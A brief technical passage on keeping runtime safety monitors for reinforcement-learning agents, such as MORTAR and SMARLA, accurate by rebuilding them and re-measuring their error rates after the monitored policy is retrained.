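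A developer who retrains a policy after adding a monitor should rebuild the monitor and measure its misses and false alarms again, because retraining changes both the policy and its Q-values. MORTAR's network predicts what will happen under the current policy, and *SMARLA*'s groups depend on the current Q-values.
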